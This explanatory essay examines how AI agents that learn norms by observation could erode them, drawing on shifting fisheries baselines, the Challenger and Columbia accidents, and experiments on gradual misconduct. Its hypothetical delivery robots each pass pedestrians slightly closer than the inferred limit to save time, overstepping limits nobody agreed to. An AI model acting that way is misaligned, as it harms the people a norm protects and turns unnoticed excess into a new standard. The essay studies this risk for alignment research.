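# How boundary-pushing agents can shift the norms they learn from

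## What does it mean for agents to move a norm they have learned?

A social norm is an informal rule of behavior that members of a group share and uphold by approving or disapproving of one another's conduct. People queue, lower their voices in libraries and leave some space when they walk past a stranger. Few of these rules are written down, and newcomers learn most of them by watching others. Some researchers want AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act with little supervision, to learn norms in the same way. But other learners can also watch these agents. If an agent's behavior departs slightly from the norm it learned, the next learner starts from slightly different evidence, and after many learners the norm can differ greatly from the original.

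### Why designers want agents to learn norms

Instructions leave most constraints unstated. Someone who hires a cleaner doesn't specify that the vases shouldn't be broken. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this to the gaps in contracts. No contract covers every case, but people manage because culture and law supply the implied terms. Reward functions, the numerical scores that an AI system is trained to raise, also miss cases. The paper proposes research on AI that can interpret incomplete instructions using the norms and laws around them, as people do.

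Writing norms down may be the right approach for a few important ones, but there are too many norms, and they vary too much, for it to work as a general method. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argued that agents will often have to learn human laws and norms because these are complex and differ between cultures. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes the hope that robots will learn norms from records of how agents have interacted, with a language model doing the reasoning, so that nobody has to encode a rule for every situation.

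Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a wider case in "Following human norms", a January 2019 essay summarised in the Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*. Shah separated learning what to do from learning what not to do. He argued that ordinary AI research will keep improving what systems can do, but that catastrophe comes from a system that does not know what to avoid. Norms are largely about what to avoid, and there are many clues to them in the world. For example, a clean carpet in a busy house suggests that people there take off their muddy shoes. Shah also thought norms would be easier to learn than human values, because people learn their society's norms quite well but find it much harder to say what their values are. He claimed only that a norm-following system might avoid catastrophe while people stayed in charge, not that it would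 share human values.

Shah himself identified change as the proposal's weak point. Powerful AI would quickly bring new technologies, which might need new norms, and a system built to follow existing norms might be unable to create or adapt to them. Commenters pressed him on this. One pointed out that the proposal assumes a group's norms are the same over time and across the whole group, which is false for large, old or divided groups, and Shah agreed that designers would have to deal with this. Another asked how much he worried about the nearest unblocked strategy, the option most similar to a forbidden one that the prohibition does not cover. Shah had written that a capable, goal-directed system would probably find it. He replied that it was too early to say, but that he thought such strategies very likely if the norms were hard-coded in some form and never updated. If the norms evolved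 at about the rate at which the world changes, he thought things might be fine.

That reply relies heavily on the system updating its norms. A system that learns as Shah suggested bases much of that updating on what other members of the group do. If those members include agents that press against the limit, the updating that was meant to close loopholes can also turn each small excess into the new standard.

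### What people do and what they approve of

Psychologists, following Robert Cialdini, divide social norms into two kinds. A descriptive norm is what onlookers see people in a group do. An injunctive norm is what members of the group approve or disapprove of, whether or not they act on it. *Cultural influences on the effects of social norm appeals* treats the two as closely related but distinct, in that people follow descriptive norms as a shortcut to a sensible choice and injunctive norms to win approval and keep good relations. What a group does can differ from what it approves of. *Behavioral contagion on social media* gives the example of organ donation, which many people think is noble but far fewer sign up for.

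A learner that sees mostly behaviour has trouble distinguishing what people do from what they approve of, because it rarely sees disapproval. When nearly everyone keeps to a norm, nobody has a reason to scold anyone, and a newcomer could watch for days without seeing a reaction. The reactions that do occur are often faint, such as a look, a step sideways or a silence. The learner can reasonably guess that common behaviour is approved, and it will usually be right, since people mostly avoid doing what their neighbours condemn. The guess fails when people put up with something they dislike.

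People also tend to assume that common behaviour is approved behaviour. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas used an implicit association test, which measures how readily people pair two concepts, and found that people strongly associate "common" with "moral". In further experiments, their participants inferred injunctive norms from descriptive ones and the reverse, and confused the two when recalling them. In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 2,671 people and varied how common they said a behaviour was. That information alone changed what participants believed others approve of, as well as their own moral beliefs. Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, likewise found that how common an observed behaviour is consistently influences how moral people judge it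 to be. People rely more on what others do in new or ambiguous situations, so this habit may be strongest where it is least reliable. A robot on a pavement is new to nearly everyone involved.

Designers cannot simply copy a human method for telling the two norms apart. Malle, Bello and Scheutz wrote in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that there was no solid cognitive or computational model of how people represent, activate and learn norms.

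The results from AI agents are mixed. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had twelve language-model agents play a public goods game for twenty rounds. Each round, every agent chose how much of an endowment of 10 to put into its group's pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared out equally. Each agent then reported privately which contribution it thought typical and which it thought socially acceptable. The agents came to agree on both, but more closely on what was typical. In the version with random groups and discussion, the standard deviation of their answers about typical contributions fell from 0.85 in the first three rounds to 0.10 in the last three. For acceptable contributions, it fell from 1.01 to 0.32. An observer who inferred approval from the contributions alone would therefore have overstated how much the group agreed about what was right.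 The agents did answer the two questions differently, which is evidence that they did not completely confuse what was typical with what was acceptable. But the experimenters asked both questions every round and fed the answers back into the agents' prompts, a reminder that agents in ordinary use don't get.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested the confusion more directly. A newcomer agent joined a debate among agents who all followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol in every message, and who answered "No response." whenever the newcomer broke it. Individual members also had habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these habits along with the rule, and the models that followed the rule best copied the habits most. In one case the rule required a single symbol, but the learner wrote down a norm that also required a triangle, the word "side"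 and the made-up word "velmish". Newcomers kept copying even when the habits used up limited space, such as opening with a sonnet when replies were capped at 200 words. Some of this copying is built into the set-up, since one version of the learning module asks a model to edit the newcomer's message until it resembles the others. But versions designed to attend to the refusals also copied, though somewhat less.

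*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) reports something close to the opposite. A newcomer moves around a simulated café or shop for 200 steps as one of six to ten agents, and a red X appears for one step on any agent that breaks a hidden, arbitrary norm. The best model, Claude Opus 5, later finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes on the layout where it had learned the norm. Models revised their beliefs mainly after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after seeing others behave acceptably. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that it must keep a distance of six from agents of another group. It saw other agents come closer 173 times without a penalty, but kept the belief until it was penalized itself. When the experimenters gave all the background agents an extra habit that nobody punished, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit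 for the norm, but they tested this only on eight norms it had already mastered.

The difference probably lies in how visible the disapproval was. In NormGym a red X marks each violation, while the community that Wynn and colleagues built only goes quiet, as pedestrians mostly do when they dislike something. The NormGym result also matters for drift, because an agent that learns nothing from its neighbours' unpunished moves will not absorb their small excesses. Li and colleagues treat this failure to learn as a defect and want training that makes agents learn more from other people's conduct. If they succeed, agents will fit into human groups better, and conduct will pass more easily from one agent to the next. Neither experiment could have shown a norm moving, because both put a single newcomer into a community whose norm the experimenters held fixed.

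### How the limit moves

A norm moves through learning when agents repeat four steps.

1. An agent observes what others do, and whatever reactions their conduct draws.
2. From these observations it estimates the boundary of acceptable behaviour, its inferred limit.
3. It acts slightly beyond that limit. The excess is the push, and an agent that does this is a boundary-pushing agent, whether it pushes on purpose or as a by-product of pursuing its goal.
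4. Its act joins the reference pool, the set of observed acts from which the next learner estimates the limit.

Consider a town where delivery robots share the pavement with people. The designers have not specified how closely a robot may pass a pedestrian, so each robot learns this by watching. At the start, everyone leaves at least 100 cm. The first robot infers a limit of 100 cm but passes at 98 because a closer pass makes the delivery slightly faster, and nobody objects. For simplicity, suppose each new robot learns only from the one introduced just before it. The second robot then infers a limit of 98 cm and passes at 96. The tenth passes at 80 cm, and the twenty-fifth at 50.

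Each robot kept a passing distance within 2 cm of what it took to be normal, and the difference between any robot and its predecessor was smaller than the ordinary wobble of a wheeled machine on paving stones. No designer chose the 50 cm distance. The pedestrians had a view about passing distances all along, but the robots learned from passes and the absence of complaints, so they treated a descriptive norm as an injunctive one.

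The story depends on several assumptions. If the later robots also watched human couriers who still leave 100 cm, the limit would move more slowly and might stop, and it takes some mathematics to work out which. The robots must also err in the same direction each time, since one that passed 2 cm wider would cancel out one that passed 2 cm closer. The story also assumes that nobody complains.

### One violation, a copied violation and an escalating series

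People use "norm violation spreads" to describe several patterns with quite different outcomes. The passing distances of five successive robots illustrate the difference.

| Pattern | Distances passed (cm) | Limit the sixth robot infers (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| One large violation | 100, 100, 40, 100, 100 | 100 |
| Copying | 98, 98, 98, 98, 98 | 98 |
| Escalation | 98, 96, 94, 92, 90 | 90 |

The robot that passes at 40 cm behaves worse than any other robot in the table, but it is also the easiest to deal with. The pedestrian jumps and somebody complains, which gives the next robot good reason to leave that pass out of its estimate. If nobody complains, the next robot may well treat 40 cm as normal and copy the violation.

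Copying spreads a violation without enlarging it. After a thousand copies the robots still pass at 98 cm, so the damage is limited by the worst example copied. Escalation enlarges the violation, because each robot treats the last one's excess as the permitted limit and adds its own. Twenty-five robots that escalate move the norm by 50 cm, compared with 2 cm if they only copy the first robot, and the distance keeps shrinking for as long as the steps repeat.

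A finding that agents imitate one another's bad conduct supports the observing and inferring steps of the loop but does not test the push. Wynn and colleagues found that newcomers took on other agents' habits, but they did not test whether a later newcomer would carry a habit further. To show escalation, an experimenter has to let one learner's conduct become the next learner's evidence and then check whether the excess grows.

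### When a moving norm is eroding

Norm erosion occurs when an inferred limit moves towards conduct that the people the norm protects have not accepted and would have rejected at the start. For the robots, those people are the pedestrians. Their silence while the distance shrank from 100 cm to 50 cm does not count as acceptance, because most of them never noticed there was a change to refuse. The condition that people would have rejected the conduct at the start excludes changes they would have welcomed from the beginning. It is harder to apply because nobody asked them at the time.

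Many norms change without eroding. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms and compared the answers with data from twenty years earlier. Norms had become more permissive overall, but less permissive for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. If people had slowly got used to everything, norms about that behaviour would have loosened too. A general trend towards permissiveness therefore doesn't prove erosion, though the survey cannot settle whether any particular loosening was erosion.

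In a hypothetical second town, residents have lived with delivery robots on their pavements for a year and find them slow and predictable. They tell the council at a public meeting that robots may pass anyone at 80 cm. The robots there now pass at that distance, and the norm has not eroded. The tenth robot in the first town also passes at 80 cm, so nobody could tell from a log of passing distances alone which town it came from.

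## What do declining fisheries and the Challenger accident show about slipping standards?

Each robot in the first town took its predecessor's passing distance as normal, and only the first robot had seen everyone leave 100 cm. Long before delivery robots existed, researchers described similar losses of a standard among scientists who assess fish stocks and among Space Shuttle engineers. The causes differed, because the fisheries scientists had never known the old standard, while the shuttle engineers had it in their files the whole time.

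### Each generation's fish

To tell whether a fish stock has declined, a scientist compares it with an earlier state, called a baseline. In a 1995 essay, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of his colleagues used the stocks at the start of their own careers as their baseline. Suppose a stock falls by 30% during each of three successive careers. Each scientist correctly reports a 30% loss, but none reports that about two-thirds of the original stock is gone. Pauly called this the shifting-baseline syndrome. It also distorts recovery plans, since a scientist who takes a depleted stock as normal will try to restore it only to that level.

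The information that would correct the baseline often existed as stories, which fisheries scientists had no accepted way to put into a stock assessment. Pauly mentioned a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, complained about bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, the sea between Denmark and Sweden. Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023) point out in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* that an Australian official, H. C. Dannevig, had come close to finding a way to use such accounts much earlier. In 1903 he looked at how fishers answered when asked whether the supply of Murray cod was the same as before or falling off. Their opinions changed gradually and evenly from the younger men to the older, and Dannevig took this as a sign of how the supply was changing.

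The fact that older people remember more fish does not prove that anyone has forgotten how plentiful fish once were. In 2009, Papworth and colleagues set out what evidence would show shifting baseline syndrome and separated two forms of it. In generational amnesia, younger people don't know what conditions were like before their time because the knowledge never reached them. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change forget the earlier conditions and believe things were always as they are now.

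Papworth and colleagues set two conditions for claiming either form. The environment must have changed, and the changes people report must fit the biological data. If the stock never declined, an old fisher who recalls bigger catches may just be nostalgic. If people's reports don't fit the data, young and old may disagree because the old are wrong. When both conditions hold, a difference between age groups suggests generational amnesia, and a belief that nothing has changed suggests personal amnesia. Papworth and colleagues found signs of both forms in one of their three case studies, a survey of residents of a Yorkshire village about local birds.

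A survey in Mexico's Gulf of California measured how standards slipped from one generation of fishers to the next. The researchers interviewed 108 fishers from three generations, in a region where fish populations had fallen steeply over about 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common or that sites near the shore had ever been productive, although people who remembered both were still alive.

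Some of that gap would appear even if nobody had forgotten anything, because older fishers have had more years in which to see a site fail and more days from which to pick the best one. This probably can't explain a 25-fold difference in catch, but it could more easily explain the differences in the counts of species and sites. The stronger evidence for amnesia is that most young fishers didn't know large fish used to be common, though they could have learned this from their elders. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California*, a later study that also used interviews, reduces the bias from longer careers by asking about a fixed period. Older fishers there reported a greater relative fall in abundance since 1970 than younger fishers, who presumably had to judge the early years from hearsay, which is the situation Pauly was worried about.

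By 2023, Pauly's one-page paper had been cited 1,560 times, and Alleway and colleagues thought the evidence for the idea lagged behind its popularity. They accept that people's baselines vary, but they found little empirical work on why a whole group's baseline would shift without anyone noticing, the kind of shift that would make it a syndrome. They also cite research in which shifting baselines had little or no influence on how people perceived environmental change.

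They also object to how people use old baselines. Someone shocked by present damage can wrongly imagine that the past was untouched by humans. Colonial governments used this idea to justify taking land, casting the Indigenous people who had looked after it as primitive or destructive. So an earlier baseline isn't necessarily fair, and it matters who chose it. Alleway and colleagues also describe the syndrome working in reverse: when a species recovers, people who grew up without it may see it as invasive or too abundant. In the first town, a robot that went back to leaving 100 cm might look faulty to anyone who had only known 50 cm.

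### How O-ring damage became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after a joint in one of its two booster rockets failed. Two rubber O-rings were meant to seal each joint, a primary ring and a secondary ring as a backup. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident reported that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

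In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) explained how that expectation gave way. She called the process the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept repeated departures from its own standard. In an interview for Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, she said that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

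In a 1977 pressure test, before the first flight, the joint opened slightly where Thiokol had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol doubted that the opening would cause significant problems, and the joint flew without the redesign Ray wanted. Once the shuttle was flying, engineers took the recovered boosters apart after each mission and found damage. Four flights in the Commission's record show how the limit on acceptable damage moved.

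| Flight | Damage that engineers found | What reviewers did before a later flight |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inch into a primary ring | Did not discuss it |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Primary rings in two joints had eroded | Accepted some erosion, citing a calculated maximum of 0.090 inch |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot had passed primary rings, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time | Accepted it, citing short exposure and the backup ring |
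| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inch and never sealed, and the secondary ring behind it had lost 0.032 inch | Blamed the leak test and proposed a higher test pressure |

The engineers had technical reasons for most of this. After flight 41-B, they relied on Thiokol's calculation that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inch from a primary ring, and on a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inch missing still held pressure. That left a margin of about 5%. The original standard allowed no damage, but reviewers now accepted any damage below the calculated maximum.

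Flight 51-B then produced nearly twice the maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later explained that the 0.090 figure assumed the primary ring had sealed, and on this flight it never did. The putty that shielded the rings from hot gas could hide a bad seal, and the leak test before launch had used too little pressure to reveal it. Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches until the problem was resolved. He then waived it for Challenger's last flight and the six flights before it.

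The remedy also made the original problem worse. Air from the leak test blew holes in the putty, and these holes focused hot gas onto the rings. Engineers at both organisations knew this, but they wanted to be sure that each ring sealed. When technicians raised the test pressure from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damaged rings or escaping gas in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56%. It rose to 88% after they raised the pressure to 200.

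In Vaughan's account, the same five steps recur: a sign of danger appears, officials acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. Each time, the engineers compared new damage with what they had accepted the time before. Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that a launch constraint required his team to check whether new damage fell within their "experience base". After a safe flight, any anomaly joined this reference pool for later decisions, which made a similar anomaly easier to accept next time. The Commission found that tracking only anomalies outside the pool allowed major problems to drop out of NASA's reports.

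The damage varied from flight to flight rather than growing steadily. In the joints between booster segments, the kind that failed on Challenger, the 0.053 inch from 1981 remained the deepest erosion engineers ever found on a primary ring. Some flights had no damage. After flight 41-D came back with eroded rings in August 1984, the next two missions returned clean, and then 51-C had worse damage overall than any flight before it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how this misled people, because engineers found a fault and fixed it, the shuttle kept coming back, and the fixes seemed to work. Over time, people had explanations for a wider range of damage.

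The earlier safe returns were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger's last launch was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 38% chance of completing the first 24 without one. On the night before the launch, managers compared temperatures only for flights with ring damage and saw no pattern. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it was clear that damage was more common at low temperatures, and Challenger's joints had been at 31 degrees Fahrenheit. All four earlier launches with joints at 63 degrees or below had produced damage, compared with three incidents in twenty launches at 66 degrees or above.

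### The foam that struck Columbia

Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle after a similar history. Insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank during Columbia's launch and struck the wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Foam had been coming off for years. According to The Washington Times (2003), investigators found that the bipod, part of the structure joining the tank to the shuttle, had shed foam on at least seven of the 70 launches that NASA had filmed. A week earlier, NASA's administrator had known of only four bipod foam strikes on a shuttle. None of the earlier strikes had caused a disaster, and Steven Wallace, one of the investigators, thought this might have led NASA to ignore the problem.

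The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) compared the foam with the O-rings and used Vaughan's term for both. The board noted in another chapter that, during the Challenger inquiry, the shuttle programme's manager had cited the handling of loose foam as an example of how well the programme managed risk.

### Did the people at NASA really think the damage was normal?

Vaughan was arguing against a harsher account. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Presidential Commission found that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous, and that they failed to tell senior officials or to act in time. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, in which each survival becomes a reason to lower the standard a little. On this view, Vaughan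 is too generous, because the people who understood the danger best had not come to see it as normal, and their managers overrode or ignored them.

Much in the record supports this. Ray drafted a January 1979 memo calling Thiokol's position on the joint completely unacceptable, and the Commission found no reply to it. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president in writing that a joint failure could kill the crew. His colleague Robert Ebeling came to think Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the problem. In December 1985 Brian Russell, also of Thiokol, asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system while his team was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

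The Presidential Commission also found that the officials who made the final decision did not know the recent history of the O-rings. Before one flight in early 1985, an 18-page analysis that discussed the cold had shrunk to a single chart by the time it reached the top-level review, and the chart did not mention temperature. Because the information had not reached them, these officials could not have grown used to the O-ring damage.

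Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's answer to the roulette comparison. She wrote that nobody was playing roulette, because analysis of the damage and the success of later missions had convinced them that it was safe to fly. According to Psych Safety's summary of her book, she found no broken rules and nobody who knowingly gambled with lives. She attributed the launch decision to people conforming to their organisation's norms.

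Boisjoly's memo partly supports her. He wrote that the accepted position, which he called mistaken, had been to fly without fear of failure while tests went on, and that flight 51-B had changed it. That fits normalization up to the middle of 1985, even among the engineers who later objected most strongly. It fits the six months before the accident much less well, because by then several of the people closest to the joint no longer accepted the risk. An organisation can evidently keep its working limit, or keep moving it, after some of its members have stopped believing in it. Anyone who inferred that limit from launches alone would have missed the objections in the memos.

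### Forgetting and reinterpreting

One difference between the fisheries and shuttle mechanisms is whether members of the group knew the original standard. Most of the young fishers in the Gulf of California could not have said what it was, but Mulloy could. He joined the booster programme in November 1982, a year after the first erosion in flight, and he told the Presidential Commission that nobody had anticipated erosion when he took over and that its appearance was a bad sign. When a commissioner suggested that the criteria for flying had loosened as the damage grew, Mulloy agreed, at least about the case in which a primary ring had never sealed.

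The shuttle engineers' records survived, but people came to interpret them differently. In December 1982, Marshall formally stopped counting the secondary ring as a reliable backup because tests had shown that it could lose contact as pressure rose. In February 1985, the chart at the top-level review still listed redundancy as a reason to fly. That August, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every earlier case of ring damage and concluded that it was safe to continue. The Commission later judged that the history in that briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

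In Pauly's account the standard slips because observers are replaced, though personal amnesia can have the same effect on people who stay. The same people can also reinterpret a standard within a few months, as long as each departure from it ends without a disaster and somebody can explain why. Better archives would help a group that forgets more than one that reinterprets. Any remedy based on a fixed reference faces this difficulty, since people can keep the reference on file and still argue that it no longer applies.

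The two mechanisms can also reinforce each other. A newcomer at Thiokol in 1985 might have learned that 0.090 inch of erosion was tolerable without hearing that the first engineers had expected none. The group then no longer needs to reinterpret the old standard, because its newer members never learned it.

### What carries over to agents that learn norms

The closest parallel with AI agents is the replacement of one generation by the next. The delivery robots in the first town had severe generational amnesia, since a new generation took over at every step and there were no older robots to ask. Companies also replace AI agents far more often than universities replace fisheries scientists, so a shift that took several careers in fisheries could take a few years or less among agents. This part of the parallel holds only if new agents learn from the conduct of old ones, and not if a company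 trains each version on the same original records.

The same reinterpretation occurs whenever an agent treats the absence of trouble as permission. A robot that passes at 98 cm and hears no complaint is in much the same position as a reviewer whose shuttle returned safely. An agent with a perfect log can still make this mistake, because it can read a thousand passes without complaint as a thousand approvals. It is less clear how readily current models do this, since those in NormGym learned so little from other agents' unpunished conduct.

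People can make the same mistake about the AI systems they deploy. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who applied Vaughan's term to companies that become less careful about unreliable or manipulated AI output because "it worked last time".

Other features of the fisheries case don't apply to agents that learn norms from one another. Fishing made the fish disappear, and the scientists' shifted baseline only made the loss harder to see and to reverse. Agents that learn from one another can move the standard by their own conduct, with no outside cause.

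O-rings also have a physical breaking point that doesn't depend on what reviewers agree to accept. When Challenger's joint failed, NASA had to stop and investigate. A pedestrian's comfort has no such breaking point, so if people step aside a little more each month and say nothing, the robots may never cause an event serious enough to start an inquiry. Unlike the joint's safety, though, an acceptable passing distance depends on what people agree to, so a closer pass is fine if they decide it is.

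The O-ring history also includes a large jump, to an erosion of 0.171 inch, and reviewers found a way to accept that too. This makes it a poor example of small steps. Laboratory studies of gradual change, unlike case histories, can test whether small steps in themselves make people more accepting.

Both standards slipped without anyone trying to lower them. The fish declined because people caught them for food and income. Hot gas damaged the O-rings, and no engineer at NASA or Thiokol wanted a little more erosion on each flight. The nearest thing to a push was the stronger leak test, which was meant to make the joint safer but increased the damage. The standards moved only when something else happened to cause a departure from them, and the shuttle sometimes went several flights without one. But a boundary-pushing agent departs from the standard every time it acts, and always in the direction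 that helps its goal.

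## Do small steps change what people accept?

To test what the Challenger history couldn't show, experimenters lead one group to a bad outcome gradually, present another group with the same outcome all at once, and compare how many people in each group accept it. Psychologists have done this with both other people's misconduct and participants' own. The best-known of these experiments had two authors, and one no longer supports it.

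### Approving someone else's inflated estimates

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, gave participants a job like an auditor's. They saw photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside, and could reject the estimate or sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. The jar always held about $10. For one group, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other group, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round, reaching the same $14 in round 11. Both groups then judged identical estimates through round 16.

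Approvers had a small financial reason to overlook inaccurate estimates. They earned 4% of each estimate they signed and nothing for rejecting one, but a computer checked one round in ten and fined them $5 if they had signed an estimate that was more than 10% off. Signing a $14 estimate that was this inaccurate earned 56 cents against an average fine of 50 cents, an average gain of only 6 cents. Gino and Bazerman changed the payments in later studies to see whether the effect depended on them.

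| Study | Participants | What earned approvers money | Approvals after a gradual rise | Approvals after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Approving, with a risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Approving, with a risk of a fine | 43% | 12% |
| 3, first half | 73 | Approving, with a risk of a fine | 56% | 32% |
| 3, second half | 75 | A flat fee, whatever they decided | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | Judging correctly whether the estimate was accurate | 19% | 3% |

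In the first study, the gradual group gave more approvals per person, by about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large difference for this kind of research. Approvals fell when people had nothing to gain from them, but the gradual group still gave more.

Gino and Bazerman thought people partly failed to notice the decline. In the third study, they gave participants word fragments that could form either a word such as "fraud" or an innocent one. The gradual group produced fewer words about wrongdoing, an average of 0.96 out of 12 compared with 1.34. They also spent less time on each decision, 5.6 seconds compared with 7.4.

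Even if these results were sound, they would have another explanation. Participants never learned how much the jar held, so earlier estimates were a clue to the amount. In the second study, they made their own estimates for the last four rounds, and the gradual group's averaged $11.14, compared with $10.23 for the other group. Some participants may have signed because they had come to overestimate the money in the jar, which needn't involve a looser standard of honesty.

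The design also mixes up the size of the steps with the amount of exaggeration people had already seen. By round 11, the gradual group had seen seven estimates that were more than 10% too high, and the abrupt group had seen none. Separating the two effects would take a third group that saw the same total exaggeration after one early jump. That group might respond as the abrupt group did in the first study, where approvals rose from 3% in round 11 to 37% in round 16 while the estimates stayed at $14.

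There is now little reason to rely on the numbers in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*. The paper's page on Many Co-Authors gave Max Bazerman, Francesca Gino's co-author, a place to explain where the data came from. He wrote there in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, that it did not confirm the original result, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies, that he had never had the raw data, and that he did not have what he needed to reproduce the results.

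The Atlantic reported that a Harvard investigation had concluded that Gino committed research misconduct in four papers. She has denied committing misconduct. The research blog Data Colada had raised concerns about those papers, and its public account begins with *Clusterfake*. The 2009 paper was not one of the four, but it contains at least one slip. A test in the second study counts 200 judgments, although 74 people judging two estimates each would have made 148.

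One failed replication doesn't prove that gradual change has no effect, but the difference between 52% and 24% is not an established finding. The problem also isn't limited to one researcher. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš analysed 286 test statistics from 99 articles and estimated that a low share of the results would replicate. He also found signs that many studies with weaker results had never been published.

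### Getting used to one's own dishonesty

A boundary-pushing agent acts as well as watches, so it also matters whether people who cheat a little go on to cheat more. *The slippery slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) reports four studies, each with several rounds in which people could cheat. People cheated more when the temptation grew over the rounds than when they suddenly met a large one. The researchers attributed this to moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that something they would normally condemn is acceptable. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope* notes that the team used three different tasks, so the result doesn't depend on a single game.

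The effect could also be interrupted. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that the team prevented cheating in one experiment by having participants think about risk and bad outcomes just before they had a chance to cheat.

Stories from people caught in large frauds are weaker evidence, because we rarely hear from people who stole a little and then stopped. The UNC page quotes Bernie Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, describing how someone takes a few hundred dollars, gets comfortable and ends up with something big. Even in the laboratory, cheating can increase over a session for another reason. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (Reeck, 2025) discusses a "cheat-at-the-end" effect, in which people cheat more when they know the chance is their last.

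Other experiments suggest the opposite. Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, described four experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in 2017 as *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*. Participants in a bidding game could bribe an official. They were more likely to commit severe corruption when they could do so straight away than after first engaging in a minor form of it. One possible reason is that a single bad act is easier to excuse than a series, since people have to justify themselves again each time.

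The Association for Psychological Science's *Crimes and misdemeanors* calls the evidence for a slippery slope mixed. Some people follow a small lapse with a bigger one, while others do something good to make up for it.

Who benefits may matter more than how the temptation is arranged. In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (2016), Neil Garrett and colleagues had participants advise a partner on the amount of money in a jar. When exaggerating paid the adviser, the exaggerations grew over the session. When it helped only the partner, at the adviser's expense, people still exaggerated, but by a steady amount. The two conditions resemble a delivery robot that gains time from every closer pass and one that gains nothing. However, the study tested people in a single session, and nobody learned from their conduct afterwards.

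### When clear cases become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found a shift in judgement that can work against erosion. In their first study, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. After 200 dots, the experimenters began reducing the share of blue dots for some students, from half to about 6%. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Students who kept seeing the same share of blue dots did not.

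The effect persisted even when the experimenters told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they instructed people to be consistent and paid some of them to do so. It also appeared with more complex judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. In another study, participants acted as an ethics board and decided which of 240 research proposals to allow. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected ambiguous ones that they would have approved earlier.

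This could protect the pedestrians in the first town. Suppose engineers remove the few robots that pass at 40 cm, so that almost every robot leaves 100 cm. Because the serious violations are gone, pedestrians may start to feel that 90 cm is close and complain about it. If the robots learn from those complaints, their inferred limit moves back towards 100 cm.

But in the drift described earlier, close passes become more common. Levari and colleagues also tested this direction and found that when they increased the share of blue dots, people became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. If people judge passing distances in the same way, someone surrounded by robots passing at 60 cm will see less wrong with 70 cm. Judging each case against recent ones would therefore slow erosion during the first few violations and speed it up once violations were common. Nobody in these experiments was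 learning from anyone else's judgements, so the experiments cannot show at what point the effect would reverse.

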